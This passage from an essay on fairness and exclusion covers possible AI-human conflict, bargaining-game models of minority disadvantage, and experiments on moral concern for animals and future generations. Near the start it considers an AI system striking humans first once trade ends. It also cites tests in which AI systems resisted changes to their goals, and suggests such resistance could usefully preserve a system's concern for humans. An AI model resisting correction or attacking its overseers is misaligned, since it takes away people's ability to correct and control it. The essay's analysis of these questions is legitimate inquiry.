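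Peace also depends on whether the system can foresee the end of trade. In the earlier example, a successful attack was worth 20 units more than peace without trade. Suppose trade will certainly bring 3 units a year for ten years and then stop. At the start of the fifth year, the six remaining years of trade are worth only 18 units, so the system attacks. People who foresaw this would have reason to shut the system down earlier, and the system would have reason to strike before they did. The peace could therefore end while trade was still profitable for both sides.

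### What other species suggest

Some optimists expect humans and AI to coexist even without new laws, because species with conflicting interests often do. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys tolerate wolves among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys make it easier to find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them for pollination. Swimmers and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people mostly ignore plankton. On this view, greater capability makes it easier to destroy others but also to cooperate with them or avoid them, so a very capable AI would be no more likely to destroy its neighbours than other powerful species are. Humans might also find plenty of work for ants if they could explain it to them, and AI systems can talk to people.

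This argument's weak point is its assumption that greater capability lowers all these costs about equally. If AI systems learned to do everything that people do for them, they would gain less from cooperating with people, but the land and energy that people use would remain just as valuable. The examples are also selective. They leave out species that did not survive contact with humans, and many of the species that humans ignore live where humans want little. Large land animals, which need the same territory as people, have fared much worse.

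Salib and Goldstein would add that monkeys do not own the wolves and cannot reprogram them. In their model, that kind of control makes both sides strike first.

Coexistence can also leave the weaker side with little say. People feed their pet cats and pay for their medical care, but also have them sterilised. Humans living with AI on similar terms might be comfortable, but they would have no part in deciding the rules.

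### Concern that AI systems learn from people

An AI system might also protect humans because it cares about them. Binmore traces the human sense of fairness to insurance among foragers, but AI systems need not acquire it that way. Developers train them on human writing and then reward behaviour that people approve of, so the systems could pick up the habit of putting oneself in a stranger's place without ever needing a stranger's food. Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might even turn out kinder than one that had evolved through deadly competition.

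Some early evidence fits this. In tests described in *What can we say about the cosmic host*, language models tended to keep a human point of view even when given written principles meant to move them away from it. But a model may express such a view and still not act on it when doing so would mean giving something up. Models also learn mixed lessons about how to treat the weak from human writing, which includes chicken recipes as well as appeals on behalf of animals.

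If developers train concern for humans into every AI system, that concern could lead to a norm that the systems enforce on one another, though not automatically, just as customers who cared about hens could change how a farmer treated them. If enough of a system's trading partners would stop dealing with it for robbing humans, it is better off leaving humans alone, even if it does not care about them.

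In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks how well such concern would serve the weaker side. He assumes that developers can make a superintelligence do what humans want, and illustrates the result with seven imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. He doesn't argue that AI will come to care for humans.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they know nothing about disease and can only watch when colonies die. The humans in the second have more freedom. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms to release and kill. Later memoirs restrict the humans to avoid such results. Some humans may only give the ants information, but they cannot explain infection. Others may act only in ways that ants would recognise, which rules out an antifungal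 treatment. In the sixth, humans put other planets to work defending the ants but treat the anthill as sacred and never change it. In the last, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and engineers build spaceships to carry some of them at nearly the speed of light.

Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory. His council has trouble reversing roles with the ants because an ant that understood physics would hardly be an ant any more. Rowlands's test is easier to meet because it requires knowing only whether a rule would make the ants suffer. But a council that only prevented pain would be following its own idea of what is good for ants rather than theirs. Humans are better placed than ants in that they can say what they want. Conitzer also suggests that many researchers may have in mind AI whose lead over humans is much smaller than humans'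 lead over ants.

### Whether such concern would survive competition

Vinge expected competition to favour systems without such concern. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would build the unrestricted kind. Similarly, an AI system that gives humans part of what it produces has less left to invest in its own growth.

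How quickly this matters depends on how much the caring systems give away. Suppose that AI systems that care about humans start with 90% of all resources and uncaring ones with 10%, and that both would grow at the same rate if the caring ones gave nothing away. The table shows roughly how long the uncaring systems would take to catch up.

| Yearly growth without gifts | Caring systems give humans 5% of their growth | Caring systems give humans 20% of their growth |
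|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 years | 65 years |
| 100% | 87 years | 21 years |

These are long periods for a fast-moving technology. During them, the caring systems would hold most of the resources and could refuse to trade with the others or act together to restrain them, but would need to do so before losing that advantage.

If the caring systems gave humans a fixed amount instead of a share of growth, the uncaring ones might never catch up. Suppose the caring systems make a one-time gift to humans of 5 of their 90 units. They then start with 85 units against the uncaring systems' 10, and if both groups grow at the same rate, they stay 8.5 times as large. Competition therefore reduces concern for humans much faster if humans want a share of everything AI produces than if they want only enough to live on. But the gift would have to be something AI systems could do without, and land on Earth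 might not be.

Concern for humans could fade even without competition. Vinge doubted that a mind that had grown enormously would have much fellow-feeling for the mind it had started as, and it might have even less for the people who trained it. But a system that cares about humans has a reason to keep caring about them, because it would do less for them if it stopped. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. They take this as a warning about systems with bad goals, but the same resistance would help preserve concern for humans in a system that already had it.

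## What excludes a group: no chance of changing places, or no power?

A model can test whether fairness leaves out those whose place one could never take or those who have no power, because it can change one condition while holding the other fixed. The case of animals cannot settle this. Game theorists mostly use the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash. Two players must divide 10 units, and each names an amount without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The versions here allow only three demands, at first 4, 5 or 6.

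### One population without groups

Suppose people meet partners at random and tend to copy whichever demands have been getting the best results. If everyone asks for 5, everyone gets 5. Anyone who switches to 4 gets 4, and anyone who switches to 6 gets nothing, so the equal split lasts.

A less attractive arrangement also lasts. Suppose a third of people ask for 6 and the rest ask for 4.

- Someone who asks for 4 always gets 4.
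- Someone who asks for 6 gets it from two partners in three and nothing from the third, which averages 4.
- Someone who asks for 5 gets it from two partners in three, which averages 3.33.

Nobody gains by switching. If a few more people start asking for 6, those who ask for 6 average less than 4, and some of them go back to asking for 4. But in one meeting out of nine both people ask for 6 and get nothing, and in four out of nine both ask for 4 and leave 2 units unclaimed. People therefore average 4, when they could all have 5.

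The equal split is the more likely of the two. If a third of people start with each demand, those who ask for 6 average only 2, so their number falls quickly. Once fewer than one person in five asks for 6, people who ask for 5 average more than those who ask for 4, and the demand for 5 takes over. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, a survey of such models, O'Connor (2022) attributes this advantage to efficiency. The equal split is the only arrangement in which any two people who meet use up the whole 10.

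The mixture of 4s and 6s is wasteful, but it does not put any particular people at the bottom, because both demands yield the same average share and anyone can switch between them.

### Two fixed groups

Now half of the people are Blue and half are Green. Nobody can change colour, and colour doesn't affect what people need or can do. But everyone can see their partner's colour and may ask for different amounts from Blues and Greens.

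Suppose that Blues and Greens meet to divide 10 units, and that Blues ask for 6 and Greens ask for 4. A Green who asks for 5 gets nothing, because the two demands then add up to 11. A Blue who asks for 5 gets 5 when he could have had 6. Nobody can do better by changing alone, so the rule lasts. The same rule with the colours swapped would also last, as would an equal split between the groups.

The mixture of 4s and 6s no longer lasts in dealings between the groups. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner 2017) gives an example in which 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens ask for 6 and the others ask for 4. A Blue who asks for 6 averages 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, which is better than 4, so more Blues ask for it. A Green who asks for 6 averages 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, so fewer Greens do. Each change reinforces the other until all Blues ask for 6 and all Greens for 4. In a single population, people who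 ask for 6 sometimes meet one another and get nothing, which limits their number. This limit is missing between the groups because Blues who ask for 6 only from Greens never meet another Blue when they do so.

The chance of changing places matters here. O'Connor notes that every society uses age and gender to decide how people should behave towards one another. A 6–4 rule that favours the old gives most people 4 when they are young and 6 when they are old, much as if they took turns, whereas a 6–4 rule that favours men gives women 4 all their lives. If Greens could become Blues whenever they liked, they would all do so, and there would be one population again.

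However, a chance of changing places would not make the rule easier to end. A young person who expects to be old one day has a reason to accept the arrangement, or to vote for a more equal one, but still gets nothing by asking for 5 today.

### How meaningless marks can produce classes

I assumed the unequal rule in these examples. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, used a computer simulation to test whether such a rule could arise by itself. Their agents could demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Each agent remembered what its most recent partners had demanded, expected the next partner to do the same, and made the demand it expected to bring it the largest share. Occasionally it chose at random instead.

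With one kind of agent, the population settled either on equal splits or on a conflicting mixture of high and low demands, in which agents averaged only about a quarter of a pie. No agent had a permanent advantage, because agents often switched between high and low demands.

Axtell and colleagues then labelled 50 agents dark and 50 light, and the labels had no other meaning. The outcome depended on how the run began. In one run, all the agents were close to splitting equally with one another after 150 rounds. In another, agents split equally within each group after 225 rounds, but the dark agents took 70% when they met light ones. In a third, the dark agents also dominated, and the light ones often failed to agree with one another. Although no agent was prejudiced or stronger than the others, a few early accidents had led light agents to expect high demands from dark ones, and they then did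 better by giving way.

Axtell and colleagues also showed mathematically that, if errors are rare and memories long, the equal split is the most stable arrangement in the very long run, because random errors undo it less easily than they undo the others. But reaching it can take an extremely long time. Even with only ten agents in each group, populations in the simulations escaped from classes so rarely that the time it took could not be measured.

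O'Connor reports similar results from a range of models in her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). In the basic model, people copy successful members of their own group, and under many reasonable conditions the groups are very likely to end up with an unequal rule. She also shows that groups can help people coordinate. Suppose two people must do different jobs to get anything done, and the better job is worth 2 and the worse one 1. In a single population with no way of telling who should do which, the stable mixture has two-thirds of people trying for the better job, and everyone averages 0.67. If men always take the better job when they meet women, men get 2 and women get 1, which is still more than the 0.67 women would average without groups. Such a rule can therefore last partly because the people it disadvantages would lose by simply abandoning it.

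### How a minority can lose through numbers alone

In the simulations so far, either group could come out ahead. Bruner tested whether relative group size matters. He used the demands 4, 5 and 6 and let each demand spread within a group when it earned more than the group's average. With groups of equal size, nearly 60% of his runs ended in an equal split between them, and each group came out ahead in about half of the rest. When one group made up only 1% of the population, it got 4 in about 62% of runs and 6 in less than 7%.

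This happens because the two groups learn at different speeds. Members of a 1% minority deal with the majority in 99 meetings out of 100, so they quickly adjust to it. Members of the majority hardly ever meet them and have little reason to adjust. If the majority's demands start out evenly divided among 4, 5 and 6, a minority member averages 4 by asking for 4, 3.33 by asking for 5 and 2 by asking for 6. The minority therefore learns to ask for 4, and the majority later finds that it can ask for 6. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) compares the advantage of learning slowly to that of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away his steering wheel, forcing the other driver to swerve.

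The rule can still arise if the minority keeps to itself. If a fifth of the population is Green and people mix at random, 80% of a Green's meetings and 20% of a Blue's are with the other colour. If everyone meets more of their own kind, those figures might fall to 64% and 16%, but Greens still have four times as much reason to adjust. A bad rule would harm Greens less, though, since it would apply to fewer of their meetings.

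Whether the small group loses depends on what it does while learning. O'Connor ran a different model, in which agents learn from their own experience, and varied how far apart the demands were. The table shows what each demand yields on average against a partner equally likely to make any of the three, and which group her simulations tended to favour.

| Possible demands | Lowest demand | Demand for 5 | Highest demand | Group at an advantage |
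|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 | The larger |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | The larger |
| 2, 5 or 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | The smaller, slightly |

In the last row, asking for a lot brings a higher return than asking for little, so fast learning becomes a slight advantage. Bruner found a stronger reversal in a game where two groups want to meet but prefer different places. A minority of 5% got its favourite place in over 64% of runs, because its members did best by going there from the start and the majority eventually joined them. Either group can gain in contests where each side may fight or yield. According to *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022), majorities gain when conflict is very damaging, while minorities gain when it does little damage.

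Fear of going without makes things worse for the minority. When O'Connor's agents valued each extra unit less than the one before, the larger group gained the advantage even with demands of 2, 5 and 8, because a certain 2 now mattered more than a chance of 8. Foragers insure one another generously because they fear going without, but when fixed groups bargain, the same fear leads the more anxious side to settle for less. O'Connor cites survey evidence that people with fewer assets are more averse to risk, so a poor minority would be especially exposed to this disadvantage.

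Suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. In runs where agents could demand 3, 5 or 7 and the majority made up 90% of the population, she had agents sometimes demand 7 from the first outsider they met. As they did so more often, the share of runs that ended with the majority taking 7 rose from 20% to about 85%.

*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (2019) describes a test of Bruner's prediction with human participants. In 14 trials, 112 people divided into groups played a bargaining game repeatedly, and the results were statistically significant. But each trial had only eight people, and the models suggest that small groups settle on rules partly by luck.

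Bruner found that the effect disappeared when the same fraction of each group reconsidered its demands at each step, since neither group then learned faster than the other. It also disappeared when people often mistook one another's group. With a minority of 25%, the equal split became overwhelmingly likely once people mistook the group of more than about one partner in twenty.

So few mistakes are enough because Blues greatly outnumber Greens, so some of the partners who look Green to a Blue are Blues. Suppose each group splits equally among its own members and Greens, the minority, ask for 4 from anyone they take for a Blue. With one mistake in twenty, a partner who looks Green to a Blue is Green only 86% of the time. If the Blue asks for 6, he gets about 4.9 on average, because he gets nothing when the partner is a Blue or is a Green who has mistaken him for a fellow Green. If he asks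 for 5, he gets almost 5.0. He treats Greens fairly because asking for more sometimes loses him a deal with another Blue, even though he has no chance of becoming Green. Bruner expects people to identify race and gender reliably enough for the minority's disadvantage to persist.

### What a better fallback does

So far both players have got nothing when their demands clash, so neither group has had more bargaining power. Giving Blues something when a deal fails, while Greens still get nothing, gives Blues more power. The table shows which rules can then last between the groups.

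| What a Blue gets if the deal fails | Rules that can last |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 5–5, or 6–4 in favour of either group |
| Between 4 and 5 | 5–5, or 6–4 in favour of Blues |
| Between 5 and 6 | Only 6–4 in favour of Blues |
| More than 6 | None, because Blues do better without a deal |

In the second row, no Blue will accept 4 when he could get more by letting the deal fail, so the rule that favours Greens disappears. In the third row, the equal split disappears for the same reason.

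A smaller fallback makes it less risky to ask for more than an equal share, though it does not rule anything out. With no fallback, a Blue does better to ask for 6 than for 5 only if Greens who ask for 4 outnumber those who ask for 5 by more than five to one. With a fallback of 3, the ratio only has to exceed two to one. Blues will therefore start asking for 6 earlier, while many Greens are still asking for an equal share.

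Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, applied this idea to academics who work together. They modelled partners who differed in how successful they already were, how much they would lose if the project failed, or how well they would do working alone. In each case, the less powerful partner could end up with worse terms.

People use such advantages less than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), participants earned their fallbacks, and about a quarter of the time one of them had a fallback worth more than half of what they were dividing. Participants still responded to their positions less than predicted, which Anbarci and Feltovich describe as a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments. The models may therefore exaggerate how much a modest difference in power matters between people who are used to sharing equally.

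With that caution, the models separate the effects of fixed membership and unequal power fairly well. Fixed membership can lead to an unequal rule but doesn't have to, since most of Bruner's runs with equal groups ended in an equal split. If an unequal rule does arise between equal groups, chance decides which one loses, but when the groups differ in power, the weaker one is likely to lose and an equal split may not be possible. A small group can be at a similar disadvantage even if its members are individually as strong as everyone else.

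The demand game gives another reason to doubt the fifth step of the exclusion argument. Greens and Blues have no chance of changing places, but Greens always get at least 4 in the original game because a Blue needs their agreement to get anything. Greens get nothing only in the last row of the second table.

The models also have limits as accounts of real oppression. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the philosopher Charles Mills argued that white people made an agreement among themselves that excluded everyone else, and he pointed to conquest, slavery and killing. O'Connor acknowledges that models of free bargaining do not capture this. They can explain why one group gets 4 and another gets 6, but they assume that both sides are free to refuse a deal, which enslaved people were not.

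### Whether conventions need role reversal

The agents in these models never imagine themselves in anyone else's place, yet they often split equally. That fits an objection Robert Sugden made in his comment on Binmore's lecture. Two cars approach a crossroads from opposite directions, and one wants to go straight ahead while the other wants to turn across its path. On Sugden's reading of Binmore, each driver weighs one driver's gain against the other's and works out what the two would have agreed in the original position.

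Sugden doubted that drivers do this. In his experience, whoever reaches the junction first goes first, and when there are queues on both roads, the drivers take turns. He follows this rule because he expects others to, which usually makes following it in his interest. He thinks the rule spread because it is easy to learn and applies in many other situations. Breaking it seems unfair to him, but only because people rely on the rule and are harmed when someone breaks it. Sugden concluded that Binmore had tried to find the reasoning of ideally rational agents in ordinary human habits, and was therefore "too Kantian to be a true disciple of Hume".

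In his reply, Binmore agreed that norms usually develop gradually, through cultural evolution. But he maintained that fairness norms are special, and that Rawls and Harsanyi had discovered something real about them. He also rejected the charge that he had mixed two incompatible theories. Rational players would choose a Nash equilibrium, and evolution also settles at one, because nobody can then do better by changing strategy alone. A theorist can therefore sometimes predict the result of evolution by working out what rational players would do, even if nobody involved reasons. Binmore admitted that this method is speculative.

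The demand game cannot settle the dispute, because Binmore and Sugden would both expect people who are alike in every way to split 10 units equally. Their accounts differ more when people are not alike. Binmore predicts that working fairness norms in every well-established society will respond in the same way to differences in need, ability, effort and status. First come, first served ignores need, so drivers everywhere letting ambulances through would support his prediction. But Sugden could reply that giving way to ambulances is another convention that spread because it was useful. He would find it harder to explain evidence that unconnected societies adjust their rules to need in the same proportions.

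If Sugden is right, the exclusion argument loses its third premise, because everyday fairness never depended on role reversal and so is not limited to people who could change places. It would extend to whoever takes part in the conventions. But this would not necessarily help the losing group in the demand game.

Binmore's theory would not necessarily help the Greens either. If Blues and Greens had grown up with social indices of 3 and 2, they could all sincerely imagine being in one another's place and still find it fair for Blues to get 6 and Greens 4. On Sugden's account, people come to see breaking an established rule as unfair. If a Green asked for 5, a Blue who had counted on 6 would get nothing and would think the Green was being unfair.

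## Do people neglect the groups the insurance account says they should?

One can judge whether a lack of power or the impossibility of changing places matters more outside the models by looking at whom people neglect.

A strict insurer is a hypothetical person who cares about other people's troubles only in proportion to his own chance of having them. He would be generous to the old, because he expects to grow old, but would do nothing for pigs, other people's babies or anyone born two hundred years from now. The table compares him with real people.

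| Case | What a strict insurer would do | What people do | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old people at home | Protect them well | Rich countries spend about 8% of national income on public pensions | Insurance, or old people's votes |
| Poor people abroad | Almost nothing | Rich countries give well under 1% in aid | Insurance, or lack of power |
| Farmed animals | Nothing | Kill more than 80 billion a year, but ban some kinds of cruelty | Insurance, or lack of power |
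| Dogs compared with pigs | Treat them alike | Give more than twice as much to dogs | Liking |
| Strangers in one's own random group compared with strangers in another | Treat them alike | Favour their own group | Hope of favours in return |
| Enslaved Africans | Nothing | Britain profited from the slave trade, then paid heavily to end it | Reform at home |
| Other people's infants | Nothing | Usually protect them, though not in every society | Kinship and sympathy |
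| People disabled from birth | Nothing, unless a relative may be affected | Put them before animals, with terrible exceptions | Loyalty to the species |
| People not yet born | Nothing, except for descendants | Many leave them something, and some take too much | Concern for strangers, which varies |

Neglect of a group supports the insurance account only if other explanations don't predict the same neglect. People may care about beings they could never become for reasons other than fairness, but the more they care about such beings, the less the account can explain about whom they neglect.

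The strict insurer is a fairly good guide to public spending. The 8% for pensions is roughly the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that those countries gave an average of only 0.33% of national income in development aid between 1975 and 1996. Even Norway, the most generous, gave 1%. Almost every Norwegian voter expects to grow old, but hardly any expect to become a poor farmer in Malawi. Political power explains the contrast just as well, though, because old Norwegians vote in Norway and Malawian farmers do not.

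### Dogs and pigs

Slaughterhouses kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Over 70 billion are chickens and about 1.5 billion are pigs. The insurance account and Hume's account predict this equally well.

Neither account easily explains why people treat dogs so much better than pigs, since nobody can become either animal. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, and gave the charities $100 in the proportions participants chose. Each charity could spare one individual a day of pain for $10. On average, participants gave 69 points to dogs and 31 to pigs. When the choice was between humans and animals in general, they gave 68 points to humans and 32 to animals.

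Someone who strictly followed the insurance account would have given everything to humans, because he might one day share their pain, and would have had no reason to prefer dogs to pigs. But participants favoured dogs over pigs as strongly as they favoured humans over animals. The points were not their own money, so the results show whom they preferred to help but not what they would have given up to help them.

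To find out why people favour dogs over pigs, Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, asked 508 people how they would divide $100 between charities for the two animals. They told some to rely on emotion and others on reason. The emotion group gave $74 to dogs, and the reason group gave $63. Asked directly, participants said they liked dogs much more than pigs, on average 1.37 standard deviations from neutral. They also thought dogs mattered more morally, but by only 0.51 standard deviations. So people seem to favour dogs mainly because they like them, which fits Hume's view that people protect the weak out of sympathy.

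Reasoning had the opposite effect when people chose between humans and animals. People relying on emotion gave 55 dollars to humans, and those relying on reason gave 73. If these participants were reasoning by role reversal, it did not lead them to put themselves in the animals' place.

Usefulness may help explain the liking. A well-treated dog will guard the house and keep its owner company, but a pig yields meat even if treated badly. Diet also seems to matter. According to *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, omnivores drew sharper distinctions between animals than vegetarians and vegans, who gave rabbits and rats similar moral standing. The insurance account doesn't explain this difference, since vegetarians are no more likely than omnivores to become rats.

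### What children would do

If people neglected animals because they could never become one, children should neglect them too, at least once they know that they can never become animals. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. The boats carried different numbers of humans, dogs or pigs. The table shows the choices when each boat carried one passenger, leaving out participants who could not decide.

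| Choice | Children who saved the human | Children who saved the animal | Adults who saved the human | Adults who saved the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| One human or one pig | 57% | 18% | 93% | 3% |

When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs and 61% of adults saved the human. The abstract's claim that "almost all" adults saved the human overstates the result for dogs. Across all the choices, being a child or an adult accounted for about 36% of the variation between people. Wilks and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller follow-up, asking 61 other children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would do.

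Children saved more animals than adults did, but not because they thought more highly of them. Children and adults gave similar ratings to the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs, and to their capacity to suffer. Children who regularly spent time with dogs were more willing to save dogs, by 0.74 standard deviations, though this difference was not statistically significant in the follow-up.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested whether children simply care less about intelligence. They told participants a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys clever and others not, so that participants could choose between a person and an equally clever monkey. Adults favoured the person more than children did, by 0.74 to 0.84 standard deviations among 122 participants in the United States and 0.43 to 0.55 among 185 in Spain. But the difference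 was not significant when Spanish participants chose between one person and five monkeys, because adults no longer strongly favoured the person.

*Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports that other researchers have repeated the finding in Poland, and that British children aged nine to eleven think people should treat pigs better than adults think they should. Some children extend their concern to machines. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, preschoolers rated saving a well-behaved robot about as appropriate as saving a well-behaved human, but they rated saving a badly behaved human as more appropriate than saving a badly behaved robot.

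Wilks and colleagues suggest that adolescents learn from those around them that humans are special, perhaps as they find out how people use animals. This is consistent with Binmore's view that people pick up their social indices by imitation, but it would mean that upbringing, rather than the impossibility of becoming a pig, determines how much a pig counts. *The developmental origins of moral concern* found that total concern stayed about level during childhood and that older children completely excluded fewer beings, so concern does not simply shrink with age.

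These experiments are limited because the choices were imaginary, the participants were Western, and the researchers tested most adults online but many children in person. Choosing to save a human first also doesn't mean being indifferent to the animal, since an adult who would save his neighbour before a pig might still object to keeping pigs in crates.

### Loyalty to the species

Adults also put humans first when intelligence would favour the animal. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, asked 250 Americans whether to give medicine to a mentally impaired human or a more capable chimpanzee, both with the same fatal disease and an equal capacity to suffer. Two-thirds chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection even when the humans cannot suffer.

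These results could support the insurance account, because a participant might one day be an impaired human but never a chimpanzee. In a further experiment that helps test this, the same researchers had 559 people choose between humans and either monkeys or Atlans, imaginary beings from another planet. No participant could become a monkey or an Atlan, so someone reasoning strictly from insurance would treat the two alike. On average over four choices, 85% of participants put humans before monkeys, but only 55% to 60% put humans before Atlans.

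Some participants in the experiment read that a typical Atlan was as intelligent as a typical human, and others that it was no cleverer than a monkey. Hume and Gauthier would expect this to matter, because an intelligent species has the power to make agreements and take revenge. But it made no significant difference. The test is not conclusive, since participants had no dealings with Atlans and nothing to fear from them, and some may have found the scenario hard to imagine.

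### Groups chosen by chance

People also favour their own group when they know that chance put them there. In 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments with schoolboys aged 14 and 15 in Bristol. They told some of the boys that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, though the grouping was random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their numbers and groups, and could keep none of it. Most favoured boys from their own group.

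Some boys even accepted less for their own group to stay ahead. In one kind of choice used in such experiments, the options range from 7 points for a member of one's own group and 1 for a member of the other group to 19 and 25 points respectively. A boy who wanted the most for his own group would choose 19 and 25. The boys often chose options near the middle, such as 12 and 11, which gave their own group fewer points but kept it from falling behind.

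Before the draw, each boy had an even chance of landing in either group, so he would have had a selfish reason to vote for equal treatment. But he voted only after he knew his group, when he had no chance of joining the other. The fact that he could easily have been in the other group did not make him impartial. Rowlands therefore needs more than the knowledge that a trait is unearned to get from unearned traits to equal treatment.

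The insurance account does not explain the favouritism either, because a boy could not become the stranger in his own group any more than he could become the one in the other group. Later experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues suggest a better explanation. People dividing money favoured their own group when the recipient also knew which group the giver belonged to, but largely stopped when the recipient did not know. People seem to expect members of a group to look after one another, and to want a good reputation within it. Wilks and colleagues note that favouritism between such groups tends to appear by the preschool years, much earlier than adults' strong preference for humans over animals.

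### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

The strongest historical evidence against the strict insurer is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. In the years before Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, they carried 52% of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar with slave labour. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolishing the trade, freeing the slaves in British colonies and pressing other countries to stop cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. (The items in their table add up to 1.95%, although the printed total is 1.78%.) About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly of disease, and it caused disputes with France and the United States.

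If the earlier voter who valued food by its logarithm valued income the same way, she would pay 1.8% of her income to insure against a risk of about one in 55. Hardly anyone in Britain in 1807 faced a risk of enslavement in the Caribbean close to that.

Most of the cost was income that Britain gave up. The navy, the diplomats and the courts cost only 0.05% of national income a year, while losing the slave trade cost 0.55% and lower exports to the British West Indies cost 0.54%. These losses were real to the people who bore them, including manufacturers, merchants and anyone who bought sugar, though critics could say that giving up income from wrongdoing is not a sacrifice. Kaufmann and Pape find that the middle-class Protestants who led the movement also lost money by it.

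According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the naval patrols took over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak and freed some 150,000 people, but had at best modest success in reducing the trade. The big change came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, outlawed slave imports. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Brazil's decision to British coercion and credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

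The campaign shows that a country can make large sacrifices for people whose place its citizens will never take, but it doesn't show that fairness towards those people was the motive. Abolitionists did appeal to role reversal. Their emblem showed a kneeling man in chains asking, "Am I not a man and a brother?", which invited people to treat a stranger as if he were family. But Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for foreigners mattered less than the reformers' wish to rid their own society of corruption. The reformers also needed luck in Parliament, where at several points a mainstream faction needed their support and backed their cause in return.

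Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign against the slave trade because they knew of no more expensive international moral effort in modern history. States almost never do anything like it, and Britain itself ran the trade for well over a century before objecting. In both respects, the strict insurer's indifference is more typical than the campaign.

### Infants, people disabled from birth and people not yet born

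The insurance account gives adults no reason to protect infants. Every adult was once a baby, but nobody insures against a risk that has already passed, and a baby cannot punish an adult who mistreats it. Most modern societies protect babies anyway, including those with no relatives. This protection has not been universal, since parents in ancient Greece and Rome could abandon unwanted newborns.

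A defender of the insurance account might reply that people insure their relatives as well as themselves. Under Hamilton's rule, a child counts for half as much as its parent, so parents have a strong reason to support rules that protect children, and grandparents have a reason too. But this doesn't explain why someone with no children or grandchildren would rescue a stranger's drowning baby. Binmore could say that the rescuer mistakenly treats the baby as honorary kin, or that his neighbours would shun him if he let it drown. Both answers are plausible, but neither involves any chance of the rescuer changing places with the baby.

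It is harder to say whether the insurance account predicts neglect of people disabled from birth, because many adults may yet have a disabled child. Suppose a voter thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that a child of hers will need lifelong care. If she values her child's income as she does her own, she has much the same reason to pay for cover as if the risk were hers. But the cover depends on how much parents care about their children, and a voter who will have no more children or grandchildren has no such reason to renew it. The disabled person would also have no claim of her own of the kind Buchanan and Nussbaum defend.

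In practice, people favour severely disabled humans without any such link. The participants who divided points between dogs and pigs gave 72 points to severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to chimpanzees, although they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent. But the charity's description did not say whether the people had been disabled from birth, so some participants may have thought of brain injuries, which could happen to anyone. A better test would compare people disabled from birth with people disabled as adults, because a strict insurer would cover only the second group.

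History gives reason to doubt that he would reliably protect even them. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 disabled and mentally ill people. Many had schizophrenia, which often begins in adulthood and can occur in almost any family. Their killers could in principle have developed the same illness, but that possibility did not save the victims.

People not yet born are the clearest test, because they can't change places with anyone alive today, or help or harm them. Kinship gives some reason to care about them. A child counts half as much as oneself, a grandchild a quarter, and a descendant eight generations away, about two hundred years from now, 1/256. If everyone in the family has two children, there will be 256 such descendants, who together count as much as their ancestor. So if a policy would benefit everyone alive in two hundred years equally, he should accept a loss as large as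 one person's benefit for the sake of his own descendants, but he would not accept a larger one, even though billions of others would gain.

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Oliver Hauser, David Rand and their colleagues used a game to test what people would leave to strangers. Five players shared 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the next group of five also got 100 units; otherwise it got nothing. Most players held back even though they gained nothing by it. A greedy minority still usually used up the resource when players decided individually, but groups consistently preserved it when the median vote set a limit for everyone.

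The voting result suggests that a group can neglect future generations even when most of its members do not want to. Much apparent indifference to the unborn may therefore come from a lack of rules to restrain a minority, such as a few firms that keep polluting. The game was small and the stakes were low, so it is weak evidence of how much people would give up to slow climate change.

### How much of the indifference the account explains

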